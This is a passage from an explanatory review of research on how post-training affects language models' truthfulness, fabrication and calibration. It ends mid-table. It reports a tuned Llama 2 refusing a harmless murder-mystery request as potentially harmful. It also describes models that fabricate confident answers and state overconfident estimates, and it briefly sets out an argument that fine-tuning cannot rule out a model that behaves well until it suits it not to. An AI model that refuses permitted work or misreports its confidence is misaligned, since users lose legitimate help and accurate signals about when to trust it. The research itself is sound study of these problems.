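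The earlier example of the myth shows how this could happen. The model that split its prediction 70/30 between truth and myth has a perplexity of about 1.8. The one that gave the truth 99% has a perplexity of about 4, but it gives the true answer 99 times out of 100 instead of 70. Repeated training on a few examples may have made LIMA concentrate its predictions in a similar way, at least on one style of answer. But if the myth is more likely than the truth, concentrating on the most likely answer would not make a model more truthful. ChatGPT graded LIMA's answers for helpfulness, so its grades don't show whether LIMA became more accurate.

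Zhou and colleagues did not measure truthfulness. They asked crowd workers to imagine having a super-intelligent assistant and to say which answer best satisfied their needs. The scale ChatGPT used to grade answers described relevance, clarity, completeness and detail, and the top grade went to answers that also used headings, bullet points or numbered lists. None of the six grade descriptions mentioned correctness, so a false answer could get a higher grade than a true one if it was better formatted.

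A model can win such comparisons despite making many mistakes. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) reports that this happened on maths problems, where a model trained on LIMA's examples won more comparisons, with GPT-4o as the judge, than a model trained on 1,000 maths examples.

A year later, *Long Is More for Alignment* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) gave a partial measurement of accuracy. Zhao and colleagues trained the seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, LLaMA's successor, on LIMA's examples and tested it on four benchmarks covering reasoning, knowledge and truthfulness. It averaged 55.9%, compared with 53.1% for the base model, while training on Alpaca's 52,000 examples barely helped. They assume that all the versions know the same facts, since they share a base model, and credit the gain to better use of those facts. The hypothesis would predict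 this, but the gain is under three points, and the average doesn't show how much of it came from truthfulness.

They also found that LIMA's careful selection was unnecessary. Training on the 1,000 longest answers in Alpaca's dataset produced a model that beat the LIMA-trained one in 46% of comparisons and lost in 28%, although GPT-3.5 had rated most of those answers as mediocre. This result is a problem for the advice to curate carefully, but less so for the hypothesis, since examples that only have to indicate a format needn't be very good.

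### Comparing a base model with its tuned version

LIMA argued indirectly that the training can't have taught the model much, because a small amount was enough. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) examined the change directly by comparing base models with their tuned versions one token at a time.

1. The tuned model answers a question, always choosing its most probable token.
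2. At each position, the base model receives the question and the tuned model's answer up to that point, and ranks every possible next token.
3. The position is "unshifted" if the tuned model's token is the base model's first choice, "marginal" if it is the second or third, and "shifted" if it is lower.

One of the questions was who created Superman. The tuned version of Llama 2 named Jerry Siegel and Joe Shuster and called them comic book "artists". At that position, the base model gave "writers" a probability of 58% and "artists" 13%. "Artists" ranked third, so the position was classed as marginal.

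Over 1,000 prompts, 77.7% of Llama 2's positions were unshifted and another 14.5% were marginal. Across three pairs of models, only 5–8% of positions were shifted. The tokens that shifted most often were words like "Hello", "Thank", "However", "Remember", "sorry" and "cannot". Words that carried the facts, such as a Chihuahua's name and weight in an answer about dogs, were mostly at unshifted positions. The differences were largest at the start of an answer and faded as it went on.

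Lin and colleagues take this as direct support for the hypothesis. It is good evidence that the two models draw on much the same knowledge. But the share of shifted tokens has serious problems as a measure of how much post-training affects truthfulness.

First, one token can decide whether an answer is true. In another test, the tuned version of Mistral, an open model, was asked whether Facebook had changed its corporate name and replied that it had not. The truth of that answer depends almost entirely on the opening "No". The base model is given the tuned model's preceding text when it ranks each token, so it could agree with every token after the "No" even though the answer is false. Second, many tokens are trivial to predict. The tokenizer splits "Siegel" into "Sie" and "gel", and any competent model given the first half will supply the second. Third, "cannot" and "sorry" may be stylistic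 words, but assistants also use them to decline to answer, so a change confined to such words could greatly alter how often a model abstains.

How much post-training changes a model also depends on the training method. In *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison on models they had tuned themselves. They tuned some with LoRA, which leaves the base model's weights alone and trains a small set of additional ones. These models changed only superficially, mainly in how they began each sentence, and using 52 or even 326 times as many examples did not significantly improve GPT-4's ratings of their factuality. When Ghosh and colleagues trained all the weights instead, the models' answers changed much more throughout and became less factual.

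### An assistant without any training

If tuning mostly changes the opening words, a prompt might have the same effect. Lin and colleagues wrote one called URIAL, which consists of general instructions and three example exchanges: a request for help in torturing a friend, a question about interrogating a suspect, and a question about renewable energy. The sample answers are friendly and well organised, and the first is a refusal. The prompt is 1,011 tokens long, stays the same for every question and doesn't change the model's weights.

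GPT-4 rated answers to 800 ordinary prompts from 1 to 5 on several qualities, including factuality. The first column shows scores for base models with only a simple template around the question.

| Model | Base, simple template | Base, URIAL prompt | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 3.14 | 4.16 | 4.26 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | Not reported | 4.50 | 4.29 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 3.78 | 4.65 | 4.54 |

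For the smaller Llama 2, the prompt closed about nine tenths of the gap between the base model and the tuned one. For the other two models, the prompted base model did better than the tuned one. Three examples about other subjects can't have supplied the facts, so the base models must already have had them. Human judges compared 100 pairs of answers, rated most of them equal (71% for Mistral and 75% for the larger Llama 2), and preferred URIAL in most of the rest.

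The factuality scores are less reliable than they look, because GPT-4 scored every answer, including those that contained no facts. When asked for a good twist for a murder mystery, the larger tuned Llama 2 refused on the ground that murder mysteries might be harmful. GPT-4 found no factual errors in the refusal but gave it 3 for factuality. The base model with URIAL listed ten plot twists and got 5. Some of URIAL's lead may therefore come from the tuned model's needless refusals. Base models without examples often stray from the question, which may also partly explain the low scores in the first column.

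Later tests also narrowed the claim that prompting can replace tuning. In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024), Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues tried URIAL on more models, using a benchmark in which each question has a follow-up and answers are scored out of 10. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 averaged 6.40 with the prompt, while its tuned version averaged 8.74. GPT-4's base model got 7.96 on first questions but only 5.04 on follow-ups, where the tuned GPT-4 got 9.03. URIAL did worst on follow-ups, probably because its prompt contained no example of one.

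Part of URIAL's success had also come from the settings that Lin and colleagues used to generate text, which made the model always choose its most probable token. With those settings, a Mistral base model scored 6.61 on first questions without any examples and 7.00 with URIAL, so the prompt added only 0.39 points. A base model that seems unable to answer questions may simply have been run with settings that sometimes pick unlikely words.

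### Copying ChatGPT's manner

In 2023, many developers were training small open models on ChatGPT's answers, and some reported that their models nearly matched it. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They collected ChatGPT answers that users had posted, and trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens, about 200 times the size of LIMA's training set.

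The results surprised the researchers at first. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. The imitation of style was nearly perfect. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, the LLaMA base model also used a list 13% of the time, the imitation model 81%, and ChatGPT itself, answering a second time, 83%. The share of the imitation model's answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 99% after the first 20 million training tokens and then stayed there.

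Imitation did not make the models more accurate. On Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia, the larger LLaMA fell from 20% correct to 15%, and the smaller one from 17% to 10%. ChatGPT scored 31%. The imitators also did no better than their base models on exam questions or programming. Starting from a larger base model helped, but adding more imitation data did not. In one example, Gudibande and colleagues asked how one machine-learning algorithm improves on another. The imitator's answer had the same structure as ChatGPT's, with an overview, a list and a summary, but it was completely wrong.

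Part of the drop on Natural Questions may reflect the format of the answers rather than lost knowledge. The test accepts an answer only if it matches the reference wording, and a model trained on conversations may give the right name within a longer paragraph. Gudibande and colleagues suspect that conversational training conflicts with the benchmarks. In a more successful experiment, they trained on about 6,000 short questions and answers that ChatGPT had written in the style of the test. Accuracy rose to 27% for the larger LLaMA and 22% for the smaller. Some of this gain could be new knowledge, but learning to reply with only a name or date would also raise accuracy.

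Even so, the results support the superficial alignment hypothesis. The imitation models were trained on 150 million tokens from a model with more knowledge, but on broad tests they gained little beyond its style. Gudibande and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mostly trains a model to extract knowledge it already has.

But the study also undermines the main evidence for the hypothesis, which came from people choosing whether they liked LIMA's answer or another model's better. Raters in this study made the same kind of choice and missed a large gap in accuracy. Raters who don't know a subject and have little time tend to trust an answer that sounds confident and well organised. LIMA's answers might have been accurate, but we can't tell from its win rates.

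The style of the training examples can also cause errors. Ghosh and colleagues found models that began an answer correctly and then added invented details, apparently because long, thorough training examples had taught them to give detailed answers even when they lacked the information. Models trained on simplified versions of the same examples gave short answers and invented less.

### The critique on LessWrong

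Readers raised some of these objections at the time. *MetaAI*, a 2023 post on LessWrong, a forum with many readers in AI safety, calls the LIMA paper "straightforwardly misleading". The critic had expected to like the paper and was surprised that it included no standard benchmarks, not even TruthfulQA, the test of popular misconceptions.

The critic also objected to how Zhou and colleagues presented their main result, that LIMA's answers were "either equivalent or strictly preferred" to GPT-4's in 43% of cases. Most of these were ties, in which the rater thought neither answer significantly better. To remove the ties, the critic assumed that raters' preferences follow a bell curve and estimated that they would favour LIMA 29% of the time. Discarding the ties would give 24%. On safety, LIMA responded acceptably to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but the researchers had written most of the prompts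 and had not tried them on the other models.

The last objection was theoretical. Some of the writers on the internet are dishonest, and some of those behave well until it suits them not to. A thousand good answers could have come from an honest writer or from one of these, so fine-tuning on them can't rule out the dishonest kind. The critic therefore thought the corollary was false, and so the hypothesis was too. He or she suggested that reinforcement learning might do better because it does more than teach a model to predict text.

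One commenter defended LIMA by arguing that human judgments are generally better than benchmarks, which may have leaked into the training data or contain bad questions, and that GPT-4, then the best model available, was a very demanding comparison. This is a fair reply about usefulness, but it doesn't help much with truth, given what Gudibande and colleagues found about human judges. Another commenter pointed out that Zhou and colleagues had never claimed that a small training set would *ensure* good behaviour. The critic replied that they had promised a "sufficiently" tuned model in their corollary, but conceded that 80% safe responses might count, since "sufficiently" was not defined.

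That vagueness makes the claim as hard to refute as to confirm, since it sets no threshold. In 2026, Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried to replace it with a numerical measure of task complexity. The hypothesis could also be true even if the corollary were false. A model might have learned everything important in pretraining and still need many examples to use it reliably, if the right behaviour is hard to convey. The argument about dishonest writers is sound as far as it goes, but it isn't specific to small training sets. Friedl and colleagues' later proof covers any training based only on feedback about behaviour, including ordinary reinforcement learning.

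### What follows for truth-tracking

If the hypothesis is right, pretraining limits what an assistant can know without looking things up. A little post-training can't supply an answer that the base model never stored, but it can help the model use the knowledge it has. That may leave a lot of room for improvement, since the probes of 2022 found much more information in models' activations than in their answers.

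Post-training may still not make the model use what it knows, because the pretraining text contains myths as well as facts and the model can reproduce either. If truthful writing is one of the "formats" that a base model has learned, as the persona account suggests, a few examples might be enough to select it. But the examples in LIMA and URIAL selected the manner of a helpful assistant, and the imitation models show that a network can adopt that manner completely and still be wrong.

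Abstention fits the hypothesis least well, because no fixed style can determine when a particular model should say "I don't know". LIMA's training set included 13 prompts that called for at least a partial refusal, but those were about harmful requests, not gaps in knowledge. The people who wrote its other answers generally knew their subjects, so a model that imitates them learns to answer confidently whether or not it knows the facts.

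## 2023–2024: Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts raises fabrication

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in an April 2023 lecture that confident example answers might teach a model to fabricate. The lecture is available as UC Berkeley's *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*.

Schulman pictured a base model as holding a network of facts, and fine-tuning as learning a function that looks up those facts and turns them into answers. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported two of his examples. In the first, the model is trained to answer "Sci-Fi" when asked for the genre of *Star Wars*. If it has stored that fact, it learns to look it up and report it. In the second, the model is trained to name the spin-off film about Han Solo. If it never came across *Solo* in pretraining, it has no stored title to look up, and it may instead learn to supply a plausible title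 whenever it doesn't know the real one.

Fine-tuning can also teach a model to withhold facts it knows. Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, which restates Schulman's argument at greater length, considers a small model trained on a larger model's answers. If the larger model declines to answer because it lacks a fact, the small model may learn to decline even though it knows the fact.

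So the right training answer depends on the model as well as on the world. *Solo* is the film's correct title, but it is a good training answer only for a model whose pretraining text mentions the film. If that text ends in 2016, two years before the film came out, "I don't know" is better. The people who write training answers usually can't tell whether the pretraining text contains a given fact, and the training loss doesn't distinguish the two cases either.

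Leo Gao had put a similar point in terms of probability in 2021, in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum. Let *x* be what a well-informed person writes and *h* the information that this person has and the model lacks. A model that imitates such people perfectly must match

*P*(*x*) = Σ_*h* *P*(*x*|*h*) *P*(*h*).

Sampling from this is the same as guessing *h* and then writing as if the guess were an observation. For example, biographers who know where a singer was born name the town without hedging, so a model that imitates them picks a likely town and states it without hedging too.

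Goldberg granted that a model might instead memorise the unfamiliar answer, which would be harmless but not very useful. Some readers of his post thought this was the likelier outcome when training adjusts all of a model's weights, since pretraining adds facts in the same way. Another reader pointed out that supervised fine-tuning had reduced hallucination in OpenAI's tests of InstructGPT. But the tasks in those tests supplied a document, so the results are weak evidence about facts that a model has to produce from memory.

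### Sorting facts by what a model knows

To test Schulman's argument directly, researchers needed to know which facts a model already had. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) used PaLM 2-S, the middle of five sizes of a Google base model. The closed-book questions, which the model had to answer without consulting documents, came from EntityQuestions, a dataset that turns entries in the public database Wikidata into questions like "Where is Paris located?"

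Their sorting procedure, SLiCK, works as follows:

1. Write ten different prompts, each with four solved questions of the same kind followed by the question of interest.
2. With each prompt, record the model's "greedy" answer, which it produces by always choosing the most probable token. Then sample 16 more answers with some randomness.
3. Compare all 170 answers with the reference answer and sort the question into one of four categories.

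| Category | Rule | Example | Share of 81,700 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | All ten greedy answers are correct | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
| Maybe known | Some greedy answers are correct | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 25% |
| Weakly known | No greedy answer is correct, but a sampled one is | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) | 17% |
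| Unknown | None of the 170 answers is correct | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 34% |

For the question about Toledo District in Belize, the model's greedy answer was Belmopan, the national capital, with some prompts and Punta Gorda, the correct answer, with others, so the fact was "maybe known". It would have been "highly known" if all ten greedy answers had been correct, "weakly known" if Punta Gorda had appeared only among the 160 sampled answers, and "unknown" if it had never appeared.

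The procedure can underestimate what a model knows because it counts an answer as correct only if it matches the reference wording exactly. When Gekhman and colleagues read 100 answers that had failed to match, they found that ten were paraphrases or differed from the reference only in how specific they were. The procedure can also overestimate what a model knows, since a lucky guess among the 160 samples can make an unknown fact look weakly known. Still, the unknown category seems sound, because after fine-tuning on other questions, the models correctly answered at most 3.2% of the unknown test questions. Sorting the questions by P(True), the self-assessment score from the 2022 experiments, worked less well, because the fine-tuned models correctly answered many more of the questions it marked as unknown.

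### What happens as a model learns unknown facts

The researchers then built training sets of 6,142 questions, all with true answers. The share of unknown facts in each set ranged from none to all. Training adjusted all the model's weights and ran for 50 epochs, or passes through the set, by which time the model could reproduce every training answer. No person, place or other answer in the training set appeared in the test, so the model had to rely on what it had learned in pretraining.

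The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Its accuracy on questions outside the training set peaked after five to ten epochs, when it had learned most of the known examples and only a few of the unknown ones. Accuracy then fell as the model learned the rest. When half the training examples were known and half unknown, it fell from 43.0% at the peak to 38.8% after 50 epochs. Training sets with more unknown facts gave worse results, and the largest drop was 14 points.

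Gekhman and colleagues tested whether the unknown facts did damage themselves or merely took the place of useful examples. They removed the unknown facts and trained on the smaller sets that remained. This made almost no difference if they stopped training when performance peaked, but after 50 epochs the models trained on the smaller sets did clearly better. Unknown facts therefore did harm only once the model had learned them.

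As a simple precaution, developers can use early stopping, which means ending training when accuracy peaks on a set of questions not used for training. This is less reliable for a real assistant because developers train it on many tasks at once, and accuracy may peak at a different time for each task.

A simple formula fits the results from all the training sets fairly well (*R*² = 0.86):

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 · *K*/*N* − 8.3 · *U*/*N*.

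Here *N* is the number of training examples, *K* and *U* are the numbers of known and unknown examples the model has learned so far, and accuracy is in per cent. Each unknown fact the model learns lowers accuracy slightly more than a known one raises it. If the model fully learns a training set of only unknown facts, the formula gives an accuracy of 28.6%. The measured accuracy was 25.8%, so the linear formula is only an approximation.

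Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts, such as the locations of obscure places, also made the model worse at kinds of question that were not in the training set. On seven of these, including who founded an organisation and who wrote a book, accuracy fell by up to six points. This drop would follow from Schulman's argument if the model had picked up a general habit of answering without knowing the facts. But forgetting could also lower accuracy. Gekhman and colleagues count any previously known fact that the model now gets wrong as a hallucination, whether the model has lost the fact or still stores it and answers falsely. Later work, such as *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), investigated interference between facts as a possible cause and tested fixes.

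### Which facts are worth training on

In another experiment, the researchers trained on one category at a time. Each cell below gives peak accuracy and then accuracy after 50 epochs, both in per cent.

| Training facts | All test questions | Highly known questions | Maybe known questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5 → 40.0 | 98.7 → 98.4 | 60.1 → 58.8 |
| Maybe known | 43.6 → 43.2 | 98.4 → 97.5 | 69.9 → 68.2 |
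| Weakly known | 39.2 → 35.4 | 95.0 → 73.5 | 59.2 → 55.8 |
| Unknown | 37.5 → 25.8 | 95.6 → 55.8 | 52.9 → 36.6 |
| Natural mixture | 43.5 → 41.8 | 98.0 → 95.5 | 67.6 → 61.7 |

Before fine-tuning, the model's greedy answer to each highly known question was correct with all ten prompts. After it had fully learned 6,142 unknown facts, it got only 55.8% of these questions right (fourth row).

The same row also contains good evidence for surfacing. At the peak, the model trained on unknown facts still answered 95.6% of the highly known questions correctly, although its training set neither contained those answers nor gave it practice in recalling facts it knew. The training probably taught the model little more than the form of the task, which was nearly enough for well-known facts.

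For less certain facts, the choice of examples mattered more. Training on maybe-known facts raised accuracy on other maybe-known facts to 69.9%, compared with 60.1% after training on highly known facts. This may be because highly known facts give a model no practice at recalling answers it produces only with some prompts. Training on maybe-known facts barely reduced accuracy on highly known ones. Training on the natural mixture worked about as well at its peak, so a training set apparently needs only some maybe-known examples.

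Gekhman and colleagues take these results as partial support for the superficial alignment hypothesis. The model got most of its knowledge from pretraining and was slow to add more. But it learned more than a format, because the choice of training facts affected how much of its existing knowledge it could use. Fine-tuning can therefore improve recall without adding knowledge, and it works best when the examples cover facts the model has encoded but doesn't reliably produce. The effect was modest, with a difference of about three points on the whole test between the maybe-known and highly known training sets.

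All of this comes from one model and short answers, and the worst damage came after 50 epochs, far more than developers normally use. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found that shorter training can also do harm. They invented people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a field of study, and included some of them in a model's further pretraining. Then they fine-tuned the model for three epochs on questions about all four kinds of fact. When every question about one kind of fact concerned people left out of the pretraining, the model's accuracy on facts of that kind that it had learned in pretraining fell by more than half. They mostly used a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, but repeated the main experiments on three other models, the largest with 32 billion.

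The damage depended on how the unknown facts were distributed. Accuracy fell slowly at first as the researchers added unknown examples to a training set that also had known examples of the same kind, but even a few unknown examples did severe damage when there were no known ones of that kind. The overall share of unknown facts in a training set may therefore be a poor guide to the risk. Dang and colleagues found the same pattern with the real facts in EntityQuestions, which matters because facts a model has just learned about invented people may be easier to dislodge than facts from ordinary pretraining.

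### The answer a model falls back on

A drop in accuracy doesn't show what a model has learned to do when it lacks a fact. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, studied this directly. They start from the observation that a model can lower its loss on unfamiliar examples without learning the answers. It only has to learn what answers to unfamiliar questions tend to look like. The best it can do in this way is a "blind guess",

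*P*_unf = argmin_*P* Σ_*i* *L*(*P*, *s*_*i*),

where the sum runs over the unfamiliar examples, *s*_*i* is the training signal for example *i* and *L* is the loss. The guess *P* has to be the same for all of the questions. In supervised fine-tuning, the best choice is to give each answer the probability with which it occurs among the unfamiliar examples. Kang and colleagues proposed that a model learns this guess in training and falls back on it whenever a new question is unfamiliar.

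They tested the idea by fine-tuning two copies of the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 on different sets of multiple-choice exam questions. In the first set, the correct answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In the second, they were spread evenly for familiar questions, but the answer to unfamiliar ones was always B or C. Both models did well on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even spread over all four letters, and the second model's approached half B and half C.

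A second experiment used trivia questions with written answers. To measure familiarity, the researchers sampled 12 answers to each question from the base model and counted the wrong ones. They then trained three models:

| Training answers | Behaviour on unfamiliar test questions |
|---|---|
| The true answer to every question | More and more false answers |
| "I don't know" for unfamiliar questions, the true answer for the rest | More and more "I don't know" |
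| "I don't know" for as many questions, chosen at random | "I don't know" about as often as on familiar questions |

The third model is the important control. Its training data contained "I don't know" as often as the second model's did, so the phrase alone can't explain the second model's behaviour. The second model behaved differently because its data paired the phrase with the questions that this particular base model couldn't answer. This supports Schulman's main point that the right label depends on the model.

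It also shows that developers can choose the fallback. The fine-tuned model must have had some way of telling unfamiliar questions from familiar ones, or it could not have treated them differently. The experiments of 2022 suggest that the base model already had much of this ability. Fine-tuning then connects it to a response, and the connection forms whether or not anyone intends it. If every training answer is a confident statement, the model learns to respond to unfamiliar questions with confident statements. Relabelling the unfamiliar examples changes the response. (The signal may partly reflect how hard a question is for any model, a worry that also applied to the 2022 experiments.)

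Reinforcement learning had a similar effect. Kang and colleagues gave 2 points for a correct answer and took away 3 for a wrong one. A guess with probability *p* of being correct is then worth 2*p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 5*p* − 3 points on average. When "I don't know" also lost 3 points, any guess with some chance of being correct scored better on average, and the model guessed more as questions became less familiar. When "I don't know" scored 0, it was the better choice if *p* was below 60%, and the model increasingly gave that reply instead.

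A reward model can also learn a bad default for unfamiliar statements. For biographies, the researchers trained one reward model on examples written by GPT-3.5. These included many true statements that the reward model could not check, and it learned to score unfamiliar statements too highly. They trained a second on Llama 2's own biographies, in which unfamiliar statements were mostly false, and it learned to give such statements low scores. Supervised fine-tuning alone had produced biographies in which 47% of the statements were true. Reinforcement learning raised this to 53% with the first reward model and 64% with the second.

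These models were trained for a single task. Kang and colleagues also concede that their account covers completely unfamiliar questions better than the many questions that a model knows something about.

### Longer answers and ordinary instruction data

The answers that assistants learn from are usually paragraphs that mix familiar and unfamiliar facts. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024, a different group from the one behind URIAL) studied this kind of text. It scored biographies with FActScore, which splits a text into single claims and gives the percentage that a reference source supports.

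The researchers began with the smaller Llama 2, which scored 39.1 when it wrote biographies from memory and 55.4 when a search system supplied it with documents. They then fine-tuned it on one kind of biography or the other. It scored 37.9 after training on the biographies written from memory and 35.7 after training on the more accurate ones written with documents.

That gap is small, but preference training widened it. When the researchers used the document-based biographies as the preferred answers and the model's unaided ones as the rejected answers, the score fell to 23.5, and false claims rose from about 24 per biography to 35. When they instead took both answers from the model's unaided writing and preferred the one with the higher FActScore, the model scored 41.6. Training on the document-based biographies made the model less accurate even though they were more accurate than its own,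 presumably because much of the information they added was unfamiliar to the model.

Lin and colleagues then trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 3,200 instructions with human-written answers. The base model had scored 53.1 with five sample biographies in its prompt, and the fine-tuned model scored 44.7. The fine-tuned model gave about six more correct facts per biography, but also about 13 more false ones.

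Some of this decline is probably due to length, a problem Ghosh and colleagues had found with long training examples. To isolate the effect of unfamiliar facts, the researchers kept the human answers for instructions such as "Tell me a story about a pig who goes to the moon", but replaced the answers to factual questions with the base model's own. The score rose to 49.5. False claims fell from 26.8 to 19.5 per biography, while correct ones fell only from 21.1 to 19.9. The new model's answers to general instructions were about as good as before.

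A more recent test on other models supports the idea but not FLAME's way of applying it. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter Qwen 3 base model on 3,468 instructions and had it write 500 biographies. They compared several ways of matching the training answers to what the base model knew.

| Training answers | Refusals | Correct claims | Share of claims correct |
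|---|---|---|---|
| As people wrote them | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% |
| Base model's own, for factual questions (FLAME's method) | 6 | 5,066 | 34.0% |
| Human answers without claims the base model found improbable | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1% |
| Human answers without claims the base model could not recall | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% |

The third row is the clearest evidence that unfamiliar claims in ordinary training data cause fabrication. The model made nearly as many correct claims as before, but its incorrect claims fell from about 9,000 to 6,100. Becker and colleagues also reproduced the effect by changing only the share of known claims in the training data. FLAME's method did not help here, perhaps because a base model's own answers contain fabrications, which it then learns to repeat.

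For the last row, the researchers tested each claim as SLiCK does, by asking the base model several questions about it. This removed about a fifth of the factual claims from the training answers, and when too little of an answer was left, a refusal could replace it. The resulting model was much more cautious. It wrote about only half of the 500 people and gave half as many correct claims. But almost all of its refusals concerned people about whom the model trained on the original answers had fabricated claims.

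## 2024: Small training sets that teach a model to report its uncertainty

A model that refuses every question it might get wrong also withholds many correct answers. It could instead give a confidence estimate with each answer and let the user decide whether to rely on it. The base models of 2022 assigned fairly well-calibrated probabilities to exam answers, which seemed a good basis for such estimates, but post-training usually damages that calibration.

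### Calibration before and after post-training

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) made the problem widely known. To measure calibration, researchers usually sort a model's answers into bins by confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ_*m* (|*B*_*m*|/*N*) · |acc(*B*_*m*) − conf(*B*_*m*)|.

Here *B*_*m* is the set of answers in bin *m*, *N* is the total number of answers, and ECE is the expected calibration error. On multiple-choice exam questions, GPT-4's base model had an ECE of 0.7 percentage points, and the finished assistant had an ECE of 7.4 points.

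Newer open models show the same pattern. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six of them on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. They ran each tuned model twice, once with the plain prompt they used for the base model and once in chat format, which marks the user's and the assistant's turns.

| Model | Accuracy, base → tuned in chat format | Error, base | Error, tuned, plain prompt | Error, tuned, chat format |
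|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 62.8% → 69.1% | 6.6 | 11.8 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 74.0% → 79.3% | 5.7 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 67.7% → 73.0% | 4.3 | 24.0 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | 81.4% → 83.2% | 4.0 | 11.3 | 13.7 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 49.5% → 58.1% | 6.2 | 38.4 | 42.1 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 73.0% → 74.5% | 10.3 | 22.3 | 24.5 |

Every model became more accurate but less well calibrated, and most of the loss in calibration appeared even without the chat format. The smaller Gemma was an extreme case, with a calibration error of 42 points, the same error a model would have if it were certain of every answer and right 58% of the time.

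Preference training may do more of this damage than supervised fine-tuning. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports that a Mistral base model and a version with only supervised fine-tuning were both better calibrated than the version that also had DPO.

The losses differ in a way that could explain this. Supervised fine-tuning keeps the pretraining loss, which is lowest when the model's probabilities match the real frequencies. DPO has the same optimum as reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the base model. That optimum multiplies the base model's probability for each answer by exp(*R*/β), where *R* is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the penalty, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose a base model gives one answer a probability of 70% and another 30%, and the first is right 70% of the time. If preference training gives the first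 answer an extra reward of 1 and β is 0.5, its probability rises to about 95%, even though it is still right only 70% of the time.

However, the same paper found base models systematically underconfident on maths problems that they worked through in writing. Base models are also poor at stating their confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked models for a percentage for each of the four options in a question, only one of which is right. The base models' errors ranged from 17 to 52 points and the tuned models' from 41 to 71 in chat format. So a base model may assign sensible probabilities to answers and still need to learn how to report them.

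Some of the tuned models' overconfidence depends on who appears to have given the answer. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues moved an answer from the assistant's turn to the user's, the models' confidence in it fell by 16 to 27 points on average, depending on how the researchers asked for it. Calibration improved by 10 to 26 points. The answer and the weights were the same in both cases, so the tuned models could give better estimates than they normally do.

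Other methods use the base model to correct its tuned version. *BaseCal* (2026) describes how to recover calibrated confidence from the tuned model's internal activations, without labels for which answers are correct. *SupportCal* (2026) found that base models were generally better calibrated on medical questions, and uses them to set one number that rescales the tuned model's confidence. If such corrections work, post-training has left much of the useful information in place and changed how the model turns it into confidence.

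The correction is easier still with labelled answers. *BAS* (2026) tested it on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions on which models' stated confidence was typically 60 to 90 points off. The researchers used a small set of graded answers to convert each stated confidence into the accuracy that usually went with it, and the error fell to a few points. But this correction can't separate a model's right answers from its wrong ones. If a model gives 95% confidence for every answer and is right 30% of the time, the correction replaces every 95% with 30%. On a second measure, which scores how useful the confidence is for making decisions, the corrected models' scores rose from strongly negative to only about zero.

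*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that models report their uncertainty poorly only because developers train for what they measure, which is mostly accuracy. On that view, training might teach a model to report its uncertainty well.

### Labels from a model's own mistakes

Researchers can't write the training answers in advance because, as Schulman had argued, whether "I'm not sure" is the right reply depends on the model. They have to test the model first and build the labels from the results.

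In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022), Lin, Hilton and Evans fine-tuned GPT-3 to state its confidence after answering an arithmetic question. They first measured how often GPT-3 got each kind of question right, then used that percentage as the confidence label for every question of that kind. The fine-tuned model remained moderately well calibrated on kinds of question that were not in its training set.

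*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) first has the model answer each training question. It then trains the model on the correct answer, followed by "I am sure" if the model was right or "I am unsure" if it was wrong. *Alignment for Honesty* (Yang, Chern and colleagues, 2023) samples several answers per question. If too few are right, it replaces the training answer with an admission of ignorance. Other versions keep the answer but begin it with a statement of confidence that matches the share of correct samples. *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (2024) similarly uses a model's correct and incorrect responses to build a fine-tuning set and pairs for preference training.

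All of these methods train the model to answer questions and to judge itself at the same time. They also don't show whether it has learned to check its answers or only that it tends to get certain kinds of question wrong.

### A thousand graded answers

In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) trained language models to predict whether their own answers were correct. They used three base models (two sizes of Llama 2 and a Mistral) and their chat versions. They labelled each model's answers to questions from 16 datasets as correct or incorrect, then trained the model to predict the label from the question and its answer. The full training set had about 20,000 examples, and they kept another 2,000 to rescale the predictions afterwards.

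They compared three ways of making the prediction:

| Method | What the training changes |
|---|---|
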